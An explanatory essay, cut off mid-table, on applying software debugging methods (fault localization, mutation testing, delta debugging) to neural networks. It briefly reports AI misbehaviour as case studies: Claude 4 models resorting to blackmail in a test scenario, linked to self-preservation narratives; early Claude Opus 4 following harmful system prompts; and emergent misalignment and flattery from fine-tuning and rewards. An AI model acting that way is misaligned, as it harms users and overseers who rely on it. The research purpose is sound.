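# Can software debugging and testing techniques find faults in neural networks?

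## How programmers find bugs, and what counts as a fault in a neural network

Debugging means tracing a program's wrong behaviour to its cause and removing that cause. Programmers have always done much of it by hand, printing intermediate values and reading code, and since the early 1980s researchers have built methods that automate parts of the search. Neural networks, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also go wrong. An automatic process called training sets the millions or billions of numbers that produce a network's behaviour, so nobody writes that behaviour line by line. Whether programmers' methods can find faults in a network depends first on what a fault is. In ordinary code, the word has a fairly exact meaning.

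### From defect to failure

Andreas Zeller's *Causes and Effects in Computer Programs* (2003) describes four steps that lead to a failure. A programmer writes a defect, which is an error in the code. Some input makes the program execute the defect. The execution corrupts part of the program state, meaning the values the program holds in memory at that moment, and Zeller calls the corrupted part an infection. The infection spreads as the program continues to run, until someone sees a wrong output, which is the failure. Every failure comes from a defect, but a program without failures can still contain defects, because a defect may never run, may run without corrupting the state, or may cause an infection that later code overwrites before it reaches the output.

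Zeller's glossary gives "fault" as another name for the defect, while *Introduction to Debugging*, a chapter of his interactive textbook, uses it for the corrupted state. Researchers who work on fault localization, in programs or in networks, mostly use the word for the defect, which is what somebody has to change.

The textbook chapter works through a short Python function that removes web-page markup from a text. Markup consists of tags in angle brackets, such as `<b>` for bold type. A tag may contain quoted text, and an angle bracket inside the quotation does not end the tag. With its variables renamed, the function looks like this:

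```python
def strip_markup(text):
    in_tag = False
    in_quote = False
    result = ""
    for ch in text:
        if ch == "<" and not in_quote:
            in_tag = True
        elif ch == ">" and not in_quote:
            in_tag = False
        elif ch == '"' or ch == "'" and in_tag:
            in_quote = not in_quote
        elif not in_tag:
            result = result + ch
    return result
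```

Given the input `"foo"`, including the quotation marks, the function should return the text unchanged because it contains no tags, but it returns `foo`. The defect is in the line that checks for quotation marks. The programmer meant "either kind of quote, inside a tag", but Python evaluates `and` before `or`, so the line checks for "a double quote anywhere, or a single quote inside a tag". The first character therefore sets `in_quote` to true while `in_tag` is false. This combination, which should never occur, is the infection. The quotation mark never reaches the last branch, which copies characters to the result, so it is missing from the output.

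The same defect causes a different failure on `"<b>foo</b>"`. There, `in_quote` is wrongly true, so the function treats the brackets as ordinary text and leaves the tags in. On `<b id="bar">foo</b>` the defect causes no failure, because the double quotes are inside a tag and the wrong condition still gives the right answer. Adding one pair of parentheses fixes the defect: `(ch == '"' or ch == "'") and in_tag`.

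*Introduction to Debugging* says that a diagnosis should show both causality and incorrectness before the programmer fixes the code. Showing causality means showing that a change at the suspected place makes the failure disappear, and showing incorrectness means explaining why that place is wrong. Causality alone is not enough, because a programmer could make the failing test pass by adding a line that returns `"foo"` whenever the input is exactly `"foo"`, and `"bar"` would still lose its quotation marks.

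In a loose sense, a program's failure has endless causes, including the electricity supply, so "cause" needs a narrower definition. Zeller defines the actual cause as a minimal difference between the failing case and the closest case that doesn't fail. In the example, `'foo'` comes through intact and `"foo"` does not, so the difference is the kind of quotation mark, which points to the half of the condition that handles double quotes. Such a cause can only be confirmed by an experiment in which the programmer changes the suspected cause, reruns the program, and checks whether the failure goes away.

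Doing this by hand on a large program is slow. Zeller counted 42,991 variables in a single state of the GNU C compiler, and a run passes through millions to billions of states. Programmers therefore use automated methods. Fault localization ranks the parts of a program by how likely each is to contain the fault, often by comparing which parts ran in failing and in passing tests. Delta debugging starts from a difference between a failing and a working case and narrows it to a small difference that still produces the failure. Regression testing reruns old tests after each change to catch regressions, which are behaviours that were right in an earlier version and are wrong in the new one. Invariant checking tests a condition that should hold every time the program reaches a given point. In the function above, the check `in_tag or not in_quote` at the top of the loop would have stopped the program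 at the second character, long before it produced any wrong output. All of these methods rely on a test oracle, which is whatever decides whether an output is right or wrong, such as a stored answer or a person.

### What a network computes

Wardat, Le and Rajan (2021), in *DeepLocalize*, describe a deep neural network as a graph of simple functions called neurons, which stand in layers, each layer passing its output to the next. In the simplest kind of layer the computation is

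$$h = \phi(Wx + b)$$

where $x$ is the list of numbers coming in, $W$ and $b$ are the layer's weights, and $\phi$ is a simple fixed function, for instance one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The weights stay the same from one input to the next. The numbers in $h$, the activations, are new for every input. Set beside ordinary software, the weights play roughly the part of the code and the activations that of the program state.

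A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its last layer produces one score for every token in its vocabulary. These scores are the logits. A standard formula turns the logits $z$ into probabilities for the next token:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

If only three tokens were possible and had logits of 5, 3 and 1, their probabilities would be about 87%, 12% and 2%. The system picks a token, usually with some randomness, appends it to the text and runs the network again, so the same question can get different answers. In *A Systematic Approach for Large Language Models Debugging*, Shbita, Gentile and colleagues (2026) say that these models remain hard to debug partly because they are probabilistic and opaque.

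Training sets a network's weights. A loss function measures how far the network's output is from the expected output, backpropagation calculates how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight, and the training program adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. A language model's first training stage, pretraining, uses an enormous body of text. The expected output is the next token in the text, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. Fine-tuning then trains the model further on a smaller, more selective set of texts, such as exemplary conversations, to turn the text predictor into an assistant. In reinforcement learning, a common later stage, the model produces its own answers and a reward score replaces the expected output.

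Looking inside is possible, since every weight and activation is there to read, but single neurons seldom have a clear meaning; one neuron may be active on several unrelated kinds of text. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller model that researchers train on the activations of the first to get round this. It rewrites an activation vector $a$ as a long list $f$ in which nearly all entries are zero, and then rebuilds $a$ from the list:

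$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e a + b_e), \qquad \hat a = W_d f + b_d$$

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Training pushes $\hat a$ towards $a$ and penalizes active entries, so the autoencoder has to represent each activation with a few items, called features, from a large dictionary. Researchers label a feature by reading the texts on which it is most active, so a label such as "legal language" is an interpretation that may be wrong. They can test a label by steering, which is Zeller's experiment with activations in place of program variables. While the model runs, they replace $a$ with $a + \alpha v$, where $v$ is a vector, often a feature's direction, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. They then check whether the behaviour changes as they would expect from the label.

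### Where a network's fault can lie

A wrong output does not prove that a network has a fault. Wardat and colleagues point out that no trained classifier is guaranteed to be correct every time, so a misclassified picture may only reflect the network's normal error rate. A fault can lie in the training code, the training data or the learned weights. *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems* (2019), an older paper, groups faults differently, putting data quality, the choice of loss function and settings such as the learning rate into its largest category, "training". Separating code from data helps with debugging because programmers have to look in different places and change different things.

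A small fault in training code can go unnoticed because the loss still falls as usual. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Amazon uses to check training runs before full training begins. A training program applies a loss mask, which selects the tokens that count towards the loss, so that the model learns to produce the assistant's replies and not the user's questions. In one framework's handling of the model GLM-5.3-Flash, the mask left out the token that marks the end of a reply. The model trained normally on everything else but was not trained when to stop. Of the 61 problems that Wen and colleagues found across three frameworks and five models, 32 were silent in this way. Another silent fault occurred during the training of BLOOM, a model with 176 billion weights. Copies of weights that should have stayed identical across processors diverged while the loss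 curve looked normal. According to *Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), the team took ten days to notice the problem and four more to diagnose and fix it.

The clearest example of a fault in training data is a missing dataset. When Anthropic tested its model Claude Opus 4 before release, early versions did plainly harmful things if the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) asked for them. They placed orders for fentanyl and stolen identities while playing a shopping assistant for the dark web. *Notes on Claude 4 system card* quotes Anthropic's explanation that it had mistakenly omitted the only fine-tuning dataset that contained harmful system prompts. Fortune (2025) reported that the problem was largely mitigated after Anthropic restored the dataset. No line of the remaining data was wrong, so searching it for bad examples would have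 found nothing.

Faults in the weights are easiest to see when someone has put them there deliberately. In *Bench the Weights*, Faro, Lopardo and colleagues (2026) use a small classifier of handwritten digits that has 16 units in its first layer and gets 98% of 600 test images right. They flipped six of the units so that each responds to the mirror image of its former stroke pattern, and they sent those six units' outputs to the wrong inputs of the second layer. The first change alone lowers accuracy to 68%, and the second alone lowers it to 63%. Neither fault comes from the training code or the training data, so rereading them would not reveal it.

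Such a clean case is hard to find outside the laboratory, because a fault in the weights normally originates in the code or data that produced them. The closest example in Wen and colleagues' collection is a loading error. Software that read in the released weights of gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model, swapped the rows and columns of one matrix in each of the model's 32 experts (sub-networks that share the work of a layer). The matrices were square, so no check of their dimensions caught the error. Training began at a loss of 17.08, compared with 1.48 when the weights are loaded correctly. Inspecting the loaded model would have revealed the fault in its weights, but a permanent repair would have required changing the conversion code.

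Natural faults rarely come with a known answer, so much of the evidence on debugging networks comes from planted faults. A model organism is a model that researchers have deliberately trained to have a known unwanted behaviour, so that they can test whether a method finds it. The term comes from biology, where fruit flies and mice serve a similar purpose. Planted faults may not resemble accidental ones. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) reports that the company has deliberately trained misaligned models, but that small changes to its ordinary training process did not readily produce coherent or subtle misalignment. A subtle model organism may therefore have to be trained very differently from a commercial model.

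### When training worked and the objective was wrong

Some unwanted behaviour has no fault in any of these three places. Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models developed a habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward for a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. That personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins in them. The company compared answers to the same task with and without the creature words, much as fault localization compares failing and passing runs. The Nerdy reward scored the answers with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets. The reward code ran as written, and the model learned what the reward favoured. The habit then spread to conversations without the Nerdy setting, partly because later fine-tuning data included model-written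 answers that contained it.

OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then, so the company added an instruction against goblins to the prompt for that model's coding tool, which a programmer would call a workaround. In a similar case in 2025, OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward. The company explained, in a statement quoted by Willison (2025), that such feedback can favour agreeable answers and probably amplified the model's flattery.

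Whether a problem is a wrong objective or a fault in the code depends on what the developers intended. Anthropic's policy is to keep the model's written reasoning out of the reward so that the reasoning stays informative. In about 8% of the reinforcement learning episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, a technical error gave the reward code access to that reasoning. This was an ordinary fault in training code, since the program did something its developers had decided against. The fault has no known resulting failure, as Anthropic is unsure how much it changed the way the model reasons.

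Intentions do not always settle what counts as a fault. In a test scenario, Claude 4 models resorted to blackmail, and Anthropic considered three explanations on its Alignment Science blog: that training on helpful and harmless conduct had accidentally encouraged this, that other training had generalized badly, or that gaps in safety training had let the model fall back on patterns from pretraining. It now holds the gaps largely responsible, but also believes the behaviour originated in internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on self-preservation, as Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports. Zeller distinguishes causes from errors. A virus that arrives by e-mail causes an infection, he notes, but its presence in the e-mail is not an error, because e-mail may legitimately contain anything. Text about evil AI is a cause in the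 same sense. The gap in safety training is the better candidate for the fault, though mainly because it is the part Anthropic could sensibly change. Zeller argues in *Locating Defects is Uncertain* that the same holds for programs, since nobody knows the correct code until the repair exists, and the defect is therefore whatever the repair replaced.

### Four assumptions behind software debugging

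The programmers' methods grew up on ordinary code and rest on four assumptions, all of which later experiments on networks put to the test.

1. A specification exists. Somebody can state what the right output is, and ideally what a correct intermediate state looks like. Without a formal specification, Zeller writes, "there are no errors, only surprises", and a person has to decide which surprises are unwelcome.
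2. The system divides into meaningful parts. A ranked list of suspicious lines is useful because a programmer can read a line, say what it is for and judge whether it does that.
3. A programmer can repeat a run. Zeller makes this a condition of any proof of causality: if the program behaves differently each time for no visible reason, a failure that disappears after a change may have disappeared by chance. Programmers use tools that record a run and replay it exactly.
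4. A repair can be local. One pair of parentheses mended the markup function, and every input that had worked before still worked afterwards.

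## Ranking suspicious training code and suspicious neurons

In spectrum-based fault localization, the most studied form of the method, a programmer runs the tests, records which parts of the program ran in each, and uses the test oracle to label each run as failing or passing. For each part, the programmer then counts the failing and passing runs in which it was active ($a_f$ and $a_p$) and those in which it was not ($n_f$ and $n_p$). A formula turns these counts into a suspiciousness score, and the programmer inspects the parts in order, starting with the highest score.

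Two widely used formulas are Tarantula and Ochiai:

$$\text{Tarantula} = \frac{\dfrac{a_f}{a_f+n_f}}{\dfrac{a_f}{a_f+n_f}+\dfrac{a_p}{a_p+n_p}} \qquad\qquad \text{Ochiai} = \frac{a_f}{\sqrt{(a_f+n_f)(a_f+a_p)}}$$

Tarantula compares how often a part is active in failing runs and in passing runs, and a part with equal rates in both scores 0.5. Ochiai is the geometric mean of the share of failing runs in which the part is active and the share of the part's active runs that fail.

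The markup function shown earlier fails on `"foo"` and `"<b>foo</b>"`, and passes on `foo`, `<b>foo</b>` and `<b id="bar">foo</b>`. The line that flips `in_quote` runs in both failing tests and one of the three passing tests. It scores 0.75 by Tarantula and 0.82 by Ochiai, the highest in the function. The faulty condition is on the line directly above. Python evaluates it for every ordinary letter, so it runs in all five tests and scores only 0.5 and 0.63. A programmer who starts at the top-ranked line still has to read the code around it to find the fault.

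The same arithmetic works on a network if "the line ran" becomes "the neuron was active". Suppose that a network gets 10 of 100 test inputs wrong, and that two of its neurons behave like this:

| Neuron | Active in failing runs | Active in passing runs | Tarantula | Ochiai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 of 10 | 9 of 90 | 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.1) = 0.89 | 8 / √(10 × 17) = 0.61 |
| B | 3 of 10 | 0 of 90 | 0.3 / (0.3 + 0) = 1.00 | 3 / √(10 × 3) = 0.55 |

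The formulas rank the neurons in opposite orders. Tarantula ranks B first because it gives its top score to any part that is active in at least one failure and in no passing run. Ochiai gives B a lower score because B is inactive in seven of the ten failures. If all ten failures have one cause, A is the better neuron to investigate, but if the network has several faults, B may fully explain three of the failures. Nobody knows which is the case before the fault is found, and neither score is evidence that a neuron caused a failure.

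### Faults in the training program

Ranking suspicious parts applies most directly to the program that trains a network, because a person wrote that program and each layer and setting in it has a purpose that another programmer can look up. The typical failure is a network that learns badly or not at all.

Wardat and colleagues built DeepLocalize for networks written with the Keras programming library. It monitors training rather than counting failing and passing runs. After each batch of training examples, it records every layer's output before and after the activation function (the fixed function $\phi$), the loss, the accuracy and the changes to the weights. It then checks these records for problems such as an infinite value, a loss that starts to rise, or weights whose average and spread stay constant when they should be changing. If a check fails, DeepLocalize reports the layer, the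 iteration and the phase (forward computation or backpropagation).

One example in the DeepLocalize paper is a classifier that a programmer had posted on Stack Overflow because it would not learn. The programmer had chosen the wrong loss function and left out two activation functions. DeepLocalize pointed to the backpropagation stage of the second layer, where the numbers first looked wrong. The loss function feeds that stage, so the programmer has to look one step back to find that fault. On 40 faulty programs from Stack Overflow and GitHub, the tool detected a fault in 34 and found its root cause in 21. The best of Keras's built-in checks detected a fault in 32, but these checks only stop the training and print where it stopped, so they located none.

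Checks of this kind catch only the symptoms that their authors thought of. Ghanbari, Thomas and colleagues (2023), in *Mutation-based Fault Localization of Deep Neural Networks*, went back to comparing failing and passing cases. Their tool, deepmufl, borrows from mutation testing, in which programmers make small deliberate changes to code and see which tests notice. It takes a trained network and makes many copies with one change each: it may halve a neuron's weights, delete a layer or replace an activation function. It then runs the test inputs through every copy, without retraining. In the default setting, the score of a layer $e$ is

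$$s(e) = \max_{m} \frac{f_m}{f_m + p_m}$$

where $f_m$ and $p_m$ are the numbers of previously failing and previously passing inputs whose result changes under mutation $m$ of that layer.

Ghanbari and colleagues illustrate this with a two-layer network that predicts from three lengths whether a mould will produce a proper triangle. The network classifies two of six test inputs correctly. Its output neurons use ReLU, but a classifier should use softmax, which turns raw scores into probabilities. Mutating the first layer affected only the two inputs that had been right, so that layer's suspiciousness score is 0. Switching an output neuron to softmax affected three inputs that had been wrong and neither of the two that had been right, so the second layer's score is 1. In this case, the most suspicious mutation was also the repair, and it raised accuracy from 33% to 67%.

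For their main test they collected 109 faults from Stack Overflow. The most successful formula was MUSE, which counts only the inputs that flip between right and wrong and averages over all the mutations of a layer:

$$s(e) = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{m \in M}\left(\frac{f_m}{F} - \alpha\,\frac{p_m}{P}\right)$$

Here $M$ is the set of mutations, $F$ and $P$ are the total numbers of failing and passing inputs, and $\alpha$ balances the two terms. Changing a faulty layer should sometimes correct a wrong answer, while changing a sound layer should mostly break right answers. With MUSE, deepmufl put a faulty layer first in 53 of the 109 cases. DeepLocalize found 26 of the same faults, and the best of the four competing tools found 30. There were 21 faults that only deepmufl found. One of these was in a network whose last layer used ReLU and therefore could not output negative numbers, although the data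 contained them. Training ran smoothly and the loss fell, so DeepLocalize had no symptom to detect.

Two features of the test make deepmufl look somewhat better than it is. Wrong activation functions make up 80 of the 109 faults and 41 of the 53 successes, and replacing an activation function is one of the tool's mutations. The test also doesn't compare deepmufl with random guessing, which would be right half the time in a two-layer network. Deepmufl examines only the finished network, so it cannot find a wrong learning rate or bad training data.

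Humbatova, Kim and colleagues (2024) independently tested four tools in *An Empirical Study of Fault Localisation Techniques for Deep Learning*. They excluded DeepLocalize because its messages do not translate into a specific fault, but included its successor, DeepDiagnosis. They began with 58 real faults that other researchers had used, and could reproduce only nine. Some of the others did not match the original report, and some did not fail when run or still failed after the supposed repair. They added 13 faults to these nine, which a program had planted in working training code. They measured recall, the share of the true faults that a tool finds, and precision, the share of the faults it reports that are true.

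The best average recall was 0.31 and the best average precision was 0.23. Some of the advice was useless. The tool UMLAUT recommended softmax for the last layer in 20 of the 22 cases, and in 73% of those the last layer already used it. DeepFD, which classifies training runs after being trained on deliberately broken ones, had the highest recall. It can detect five types of fault and tends to report about three of them at once. Nine of the 13 planted faults were of these five types, and DeepFD found four of them, while picking the same number of types at random would have found about five.

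Part of the problem was that the answer key listed only one repair for each fault. Humbatova and colleagues therefore searched for other repairs by changing one setting at a time, training each variant ten times, and keeping those that did at least as well as the known repair. Counting these as correct raised DeepFD's recall to 0.61 and its precision to 0.41. *Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2025), an extended version of the study, reports an average of 69 alternative repairs for planted faults and 28 for real ones, with 291 for one classifier of handwritten digits. Accepting these alternatives is fairer, but it also makes the test easier, since naming one of several hundred workable changes takes little skill. And if the defect is whatever the repair replaced, as Zeller argues, then a network with 291 repairs has no single faulty location.

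Kim and colleagues also tested GPT-4, by now an old language model. They gave it the training program, usually the task and dataset, and a general hint about what can go wrong. GPT-4 listed five to ten possible faults in plain language, and one of the researchers matched these by hand to the list of fault types. Its average recall was 0.91, while the best of the other tools reached 0.61 even with the wider answer key. It was also the fastest, and it did not monitor the training or run any tests. Long lists help recall, and GPT-4's training data may have included the real faults and their answers, because all nine came from public Stack Overflow posts. Even so, the margin is large. Kim and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 does well because faults in training programs are mostly ordinary developer errors, which recur in similar form in many people's code.

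Debugging methods transfer almost directly to training code because it is source code with named parts, and a programmer who reads "wrong loss function, line 6" knows what to do. FL4Deep, the tool described in *Fault Localization in Deep Learning-based Software* (2024), extends these methods beyond the model to data and deployment. It did better than four other tools, including DeepLocalize and DeepFD, on 83% of 100 faulty samples. Repeatability transfers less well because training the same program twice gives slightly different networks. Humbatova and colleagues therefore ran most of the tools 20 times on each fault and took the most frequent answer. This is practical for a digit classifier, but not for a large language model, which would have to be trained 20 times to find one wrong setting.

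### Suspicious neurons in image classifiers

When the training program is correct and the network still fails, the next step is to examine the network itself. *DeepFault* (Eniser, Gerasimou and Sen, 2019) applies the formulas for ranking suspicious code to trained neurons. A line of code may not run on a given input, but every neuron computes a number on every input, so DeepFault treats a neuron as active only when its output exceeds a threshold. It excludes the input and output layers, counts separately for each class of image, and selects the neurons with the highest scores. Besides Tarantula and Ochiai, the paper tests a third formula, D\*, which it defines as $a_f^3/(a_p+n_f)$.

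Eniser and colleagues had no list of neurons known to be faulty, so they tested their selection indirectly. They took images that a network had classified correctly and altered the pixels, by at most 10% of their range, in the direction that made the selected neurons more active. If those neurons are to blame for the network's errors, the network should misclassify these images more often than images altered to activate randomly chosen neurons. They drew the random neurons from a similar mix of layers to make the comparison fairer. The table shows the share of altered images that the network still classified correctly, with ten neurons selected each time. MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 consists of small colour photographs in ten classes.

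| Network | Tarantula | Ochiai | D\* | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 5 layers of 30 neurons | 23% | 20% | 23% | 75% |
| MNIST, 6 layers of 25 | 40% | 23% | 26% | 86% |
| MNIST, 8 layers of 20 | 13% | 13% | 13% | 87% |
| CIFAR-10, 4 layers of 128 | 20% | 16% | 90% | 79% |

On the digits, all three formulas do far better than random selection. On the photographs, D\* does no better than random selection, apparently because it picks neurons in early layers, while Tarantula picks later ones. Ochiai also does worse as the networks get wider. A CIFAR-10 network with a single layer of 512 neurons correctly classified 88% of the images made using Ochiai's neurons, against 91% for randomly chosen neurons. Eniser and colleagues conclude that no single formula is best, as researchers have also found for ordinary software.

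A later replication casts some doubt on the size of these effects. *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks* (Hashemifar, Parsa and Kalaee, 2023) ran DeepFault on networks of the same design, using all of the roughly 9,500 test digits that each network had classified correctly, whereas Eniser and colleagues had averaged over 100 altered images. With ten neurons selected by Tarantula, the eight-layer digit network still classified 80% of the altered images correctly, compared with 13% in the original experiment. The 80% is close to the original figure for random neurons.

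Hashemifar and colleagues think DeepFault is wrong to judge neurons one at a time, because a bad value does damage by spreading through later layers, so their method looks for suspicious paths. It distributes the network's output score backwards, layer by layer, with each neuron passing its share to the neurons that fed it in proportion to what they contributed. For example, a neuron with a share of 6 that received 4 from one neuron and 2 from another passes 4 back to the first and 2 to the second. In each layer, the method marks as critical the smallest set of neurons that together hold more than 70% of the output score. It rates how suspicious each critical neuron is, ignoring the rest, and joins the most suspicious ones in every layer into a path. To test a path, it alters an image in stages, raising the activation of the flagged neurons one layer at a time while keeping those in earlier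 layers active.

The path method's main result is a "fault detection rate" of 96.75%, compared with 89.90% for DeepFault. This rate is the average share of misclassified altered images in which the flagged paths were active, and the images had been made to activate those paths. Neither study planted faults for the methods to find. In the digit networks with ten neurons flagged in each layer, nearly every method reaches 100%. The path method also reduced accuracy more than DeepFault did. The eight-layer digit network classified only 31% of the path method's altered images correctly, compared with 80% of DeepFault's. However, the largest change to a pixel was nearly twice as big in the path method's images, so its advantage partly reflects larger changes to the images.

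Hashemifar and colleagues also compared formulas, with Barinel, $1 - a_p/(a_f+a_p)$, in place of D\*. In DeepFault, Barinel gave exactly the same results as Tarantula. Every neuron there has the same total numbers of failing and passing runs, so both formulas depend only on the ratio of $a_p$ to $a_f$ and must rank the neurons in the same order. Hashemifar and colleagues take such consistency as a sign that different formulas find similar critical regions, but the algebra guarantees this match. In the path method, the totals differ between neurons because a correct run counts towards a neuron only if the neuron was critical in it. There Barinel mostly agreed with Ochiai, while Tarantula selected different neurons, especially in the networks for photographs. Agreement between Ochiai and Tarantula would have been more informative, but it was weak.

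### From "active when it fails" to "causes the failure"

Eniser and colleagues' test does not establish their conclusion that training left the flagged neurons' weights badly set. Suppose that a network sometimes reads a 4 as a 9, and that one neuron responds to closed loops. Among images of 4s, the neuron is active mainly for those that the network gets wrong, so it gets a high score. Altering a clear 4 to excite that neuron will draw something like a loop and may well change the answer to 9, even though the neuron is detecting loops as it should. A diagnosis must show both that the neuron causes the error and that it is incorrect. The test shows only that the neuron influences the answer, which is part of causality.

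Even the causal test is imprecise, because Eniser and colleagues changed the image rather than the neuron. Changing pixels affects every layer, and the researchers observed that images made to excite the top few neurons usually also excited the next few in the ranking. Activation patching avoids this problem by copying a neuron's value from one run into another, leaving everything before that neuron unchanged.

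The closest counterpart for language models is OpenAI's *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025). The researchers looked for the SAE features responsible for bad behaviour in a model that OpenAI had fine-tuned to give inaccurate health information. The model had begun to behave badly on unrelated subjects too, an effect called emergent misalignment. An earlier OpenAI method compared the model with a well-behaved version, listed the features whose activity differed most, and tested each by steering. Dupre la Tour and Mossing point out that a large difference in activity may be unrelated to the behaviour, so such a list can miss the features that matter most.

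Their alternative needs one model and two kinds of answer. Since the same prompt can produce both, they collected 35 pairs of a good and a bad answer, which serve as the passing and failing runs. For each feature they asked how much less likely an answer would have been if the feature had stayed at its average level. Measuring this directly would take a separate run of the model for every feature, and OpenAI's autoencoders typically have about two million. They estimated it from the slope:

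$$\delta = -\,(g \cdot d)\,\big((a - \bar a)\cdot d\big)$$

Here $d$ is the feature's direction, $a$ is the model's activation at one token of the prompt, $\bar a$ is the average activation over many prompts, and $g$ is the gradient, the rate at which the loss on the answer changes with the activation. The estimate $\delta$ is called the attribution. If the gradient along $d$ is −0.2 and the activation is 3 units above average in that direction, $\delta$ is 0.6. Setting the feature back to average would raise the loss by about 0.6 and make the answer roughly 45% less likely. The estimate is accurate only where the gradient stays fairly constant. A feature's score is its attribution for the bad answer minus its attribution for the good one, averaged over the prompt's tokens and all the pairs.

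Tarantula could not have ranked these features, because both answers in a pair follow the same prompt, and the model's activations on the prompt do not depend on the answer that comes after it. Each feature is therefore equally active before the bad answer and the good one, and every active feature gets a Tarantula score of 0.5. Ochiai would rank features only by how often they are active. Counting activity during the answers would reveal differences, but the bad words already written would cause many of them. Attribution separates the features because their slopes differ even where their activations are the same.

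To check the ranking, Dupre la Tour and Mossing steered with each of the 100 features with the highest scores. They suppressed the feature in the misaligned model or amplified it in a well-behaved one, and had GPT-5 grade the new answers. They did the same with the 100 features whose activity differed most between the two models. More of the high-scoring features could move the model towards or away from misalignment, and their average effect was larger. The same held in a second case, with 148 pairs of answers, where a model sometimes wrongly endorsed a user's beliefs. This is fairly good evidence that estimated effect is a better guide than activity, though activity here was measured as a difference between two models, not as a count over failing and passing runs. Steering also shows what a feature can do when it is forced up or down, which may differ from what it did in the original failure.

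Activity counts can also miss faults caused by a part failing to activate. Tarantula and Ochiai both give a score of zero to a part that is inactive in every failing run, even if its inactivity causes the failure. This matters because, according to OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, several of the features that became less active after fine-tuning on bad advice relate to a helpful-assistant persona, and steering links them causally to good behaviour. Ordinary programs have the same problem, since a missing line of code cannot be recorded as active. In a network, the formula can easily be fixed by counting inactivity as well as activity.

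### Neurons or features

A ranked list is useful only if a person can act on its entries, and neurons are hard to act on. DeepFault outputs positions, such as the twelfth neuron in the fifth layer, and there is nothing to read at those positions. Superposition is a common explanation for why individual neurons are hard to interpret. Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes interpretability research, describes the hypothesis that networks represent concepts as directions in activation space, and fit in more concepts than there are dimensions by using directions that are almost at right angles. If this is right, a neuron's count of failing and passing runs mixes many concepts together, and a real link between one of them and the failures may be averaged out.

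Features are easier to interpret, at least on the evidence of the OpenAI work. Features whose directions lie closest to those of words like "fraudulent", "hacker" and "immoral" ranked high on the list for the misaligned model. The same feature topped the lists for misalignment and undesirable agreement. Amplifying it raised misalignment by 53% and undesirable agreement by 40%, more than amplifying any other feature on either list. Dupre la Tour and Mossing call it the "provocative" feature, although the name took some interpretation. The words closest to its direction include "outrage" and "screaming", but the texts that activate it most are long political arguments.

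Sparse autoencoders, however, have drawn considerable criticism. *Methodological disaster zone*, a commentary on a Stanford website, repeats the complaint that training them is more art than science. It also cites their results on AxBench, a benchmark for detecting and steering concepts in language models, where they did worse than even simple baselines. An autoencoder can only offer the features in its dictionary, and OpenAI's was trained on a single middle layer, so a cause in another layer may not appear on the list in recognizable form. Neither DeepFault nor the OpenAI study ranks both neurons and features in the same model. The main argument for features is therefore that they are easier to read, and there is little evidence so far that they pinpoint causes more accurately than neurons.

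A feature in the ranking may be easy to interpret and still not be the fault. Political writers have legitimate uses for provocative language, and a model without the feature for it would be worse at imitating them. In the misaligned model, the failure passes through this feature, which makes it closer to an infected variable than to a defective line of code. The defect is in the fine-tuning data, which taught the model to give inaccurate health information, so a programmer would have to start there to correct it.

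## Delta debugging on prompts

Delta debugging, unlike fault localization, can work on the failing input alone. It requires only a test oracle and a way to run the system, so programmers can use it on a language model whose weights are secret.

The standard algorithm, ddmin, comes from *Simplifying and Isolating Failure-Inducing Input* by Zeller and Hildebrandt (2002). In Zeller's example from *Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*, the Mozilla browser crashed when printing an 896-line web page. After 57 automatic tests, ddmin cut the page to a single line, and a second search, character by character, left only the tag `<SELECT>`.

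Finding the smallest failing input would mean testing nearly every subset, and 100 lines have more than $10^{30}$ subsets. The algorithm therefore aims for a 1-minimal set, a failing set $c$ that stops failing if any single element $\delta$ goes:

$$\text{test}(c)=\text{fail} \quad\text{and}\quad \text{test}(c\setminus\{\delta\})\neq\text{fail}\ \text{ for every } \delta\in c$$

A 1-minimal set may still contain a smaller failing set. For example, removing only one of a pair of brackets may cause a syntax error that hides the failure, even though removing both would preserve the failure.

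The simplest version of the search divides the input into blocks, starting with two. It removes each block in turn and tests the rest. If the rest still causes the failure, the search continues with that shorter input and one block fewer, though never fewer than two. If no removal preserves the failure, it doubles the number of blocks. It stops when every block is a single element and removing any one of them makes the failure disappear.

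Suppose that a prompt has eight fragments and that a model wrongly refuses it whenever fragments 3 and 6 are both present. The refusal is the failure:

| Test | Removed | Left | Refused? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–4 | 5, 6, 7, 8 | no |
| 2 | 5–8 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | no |
| 3 | 1, 2 | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | yes |
| 4 | 3, 4 | 5, 6, 7, 8 | no |
| 5 | 5, 6 | 3, 4, 7, 8 | no |
| 6 | 7, 8 | 3, 4, 5, 6 | yes |
| 7 | 3, 4 | 5, 6 | no |
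| 8 | 5, 6 | 3, 4 | no |
| 9 | 3 | 4, 5, 6 | no |
| 10 | 4 | 3, 5, 6 | yes |
| 11 | 3 | 5, 6 | no |
| 12 | 5 | 3, 6 | yes |
| 13 | 3 | 6 | no |
| 14 | 6 | 3 | no |

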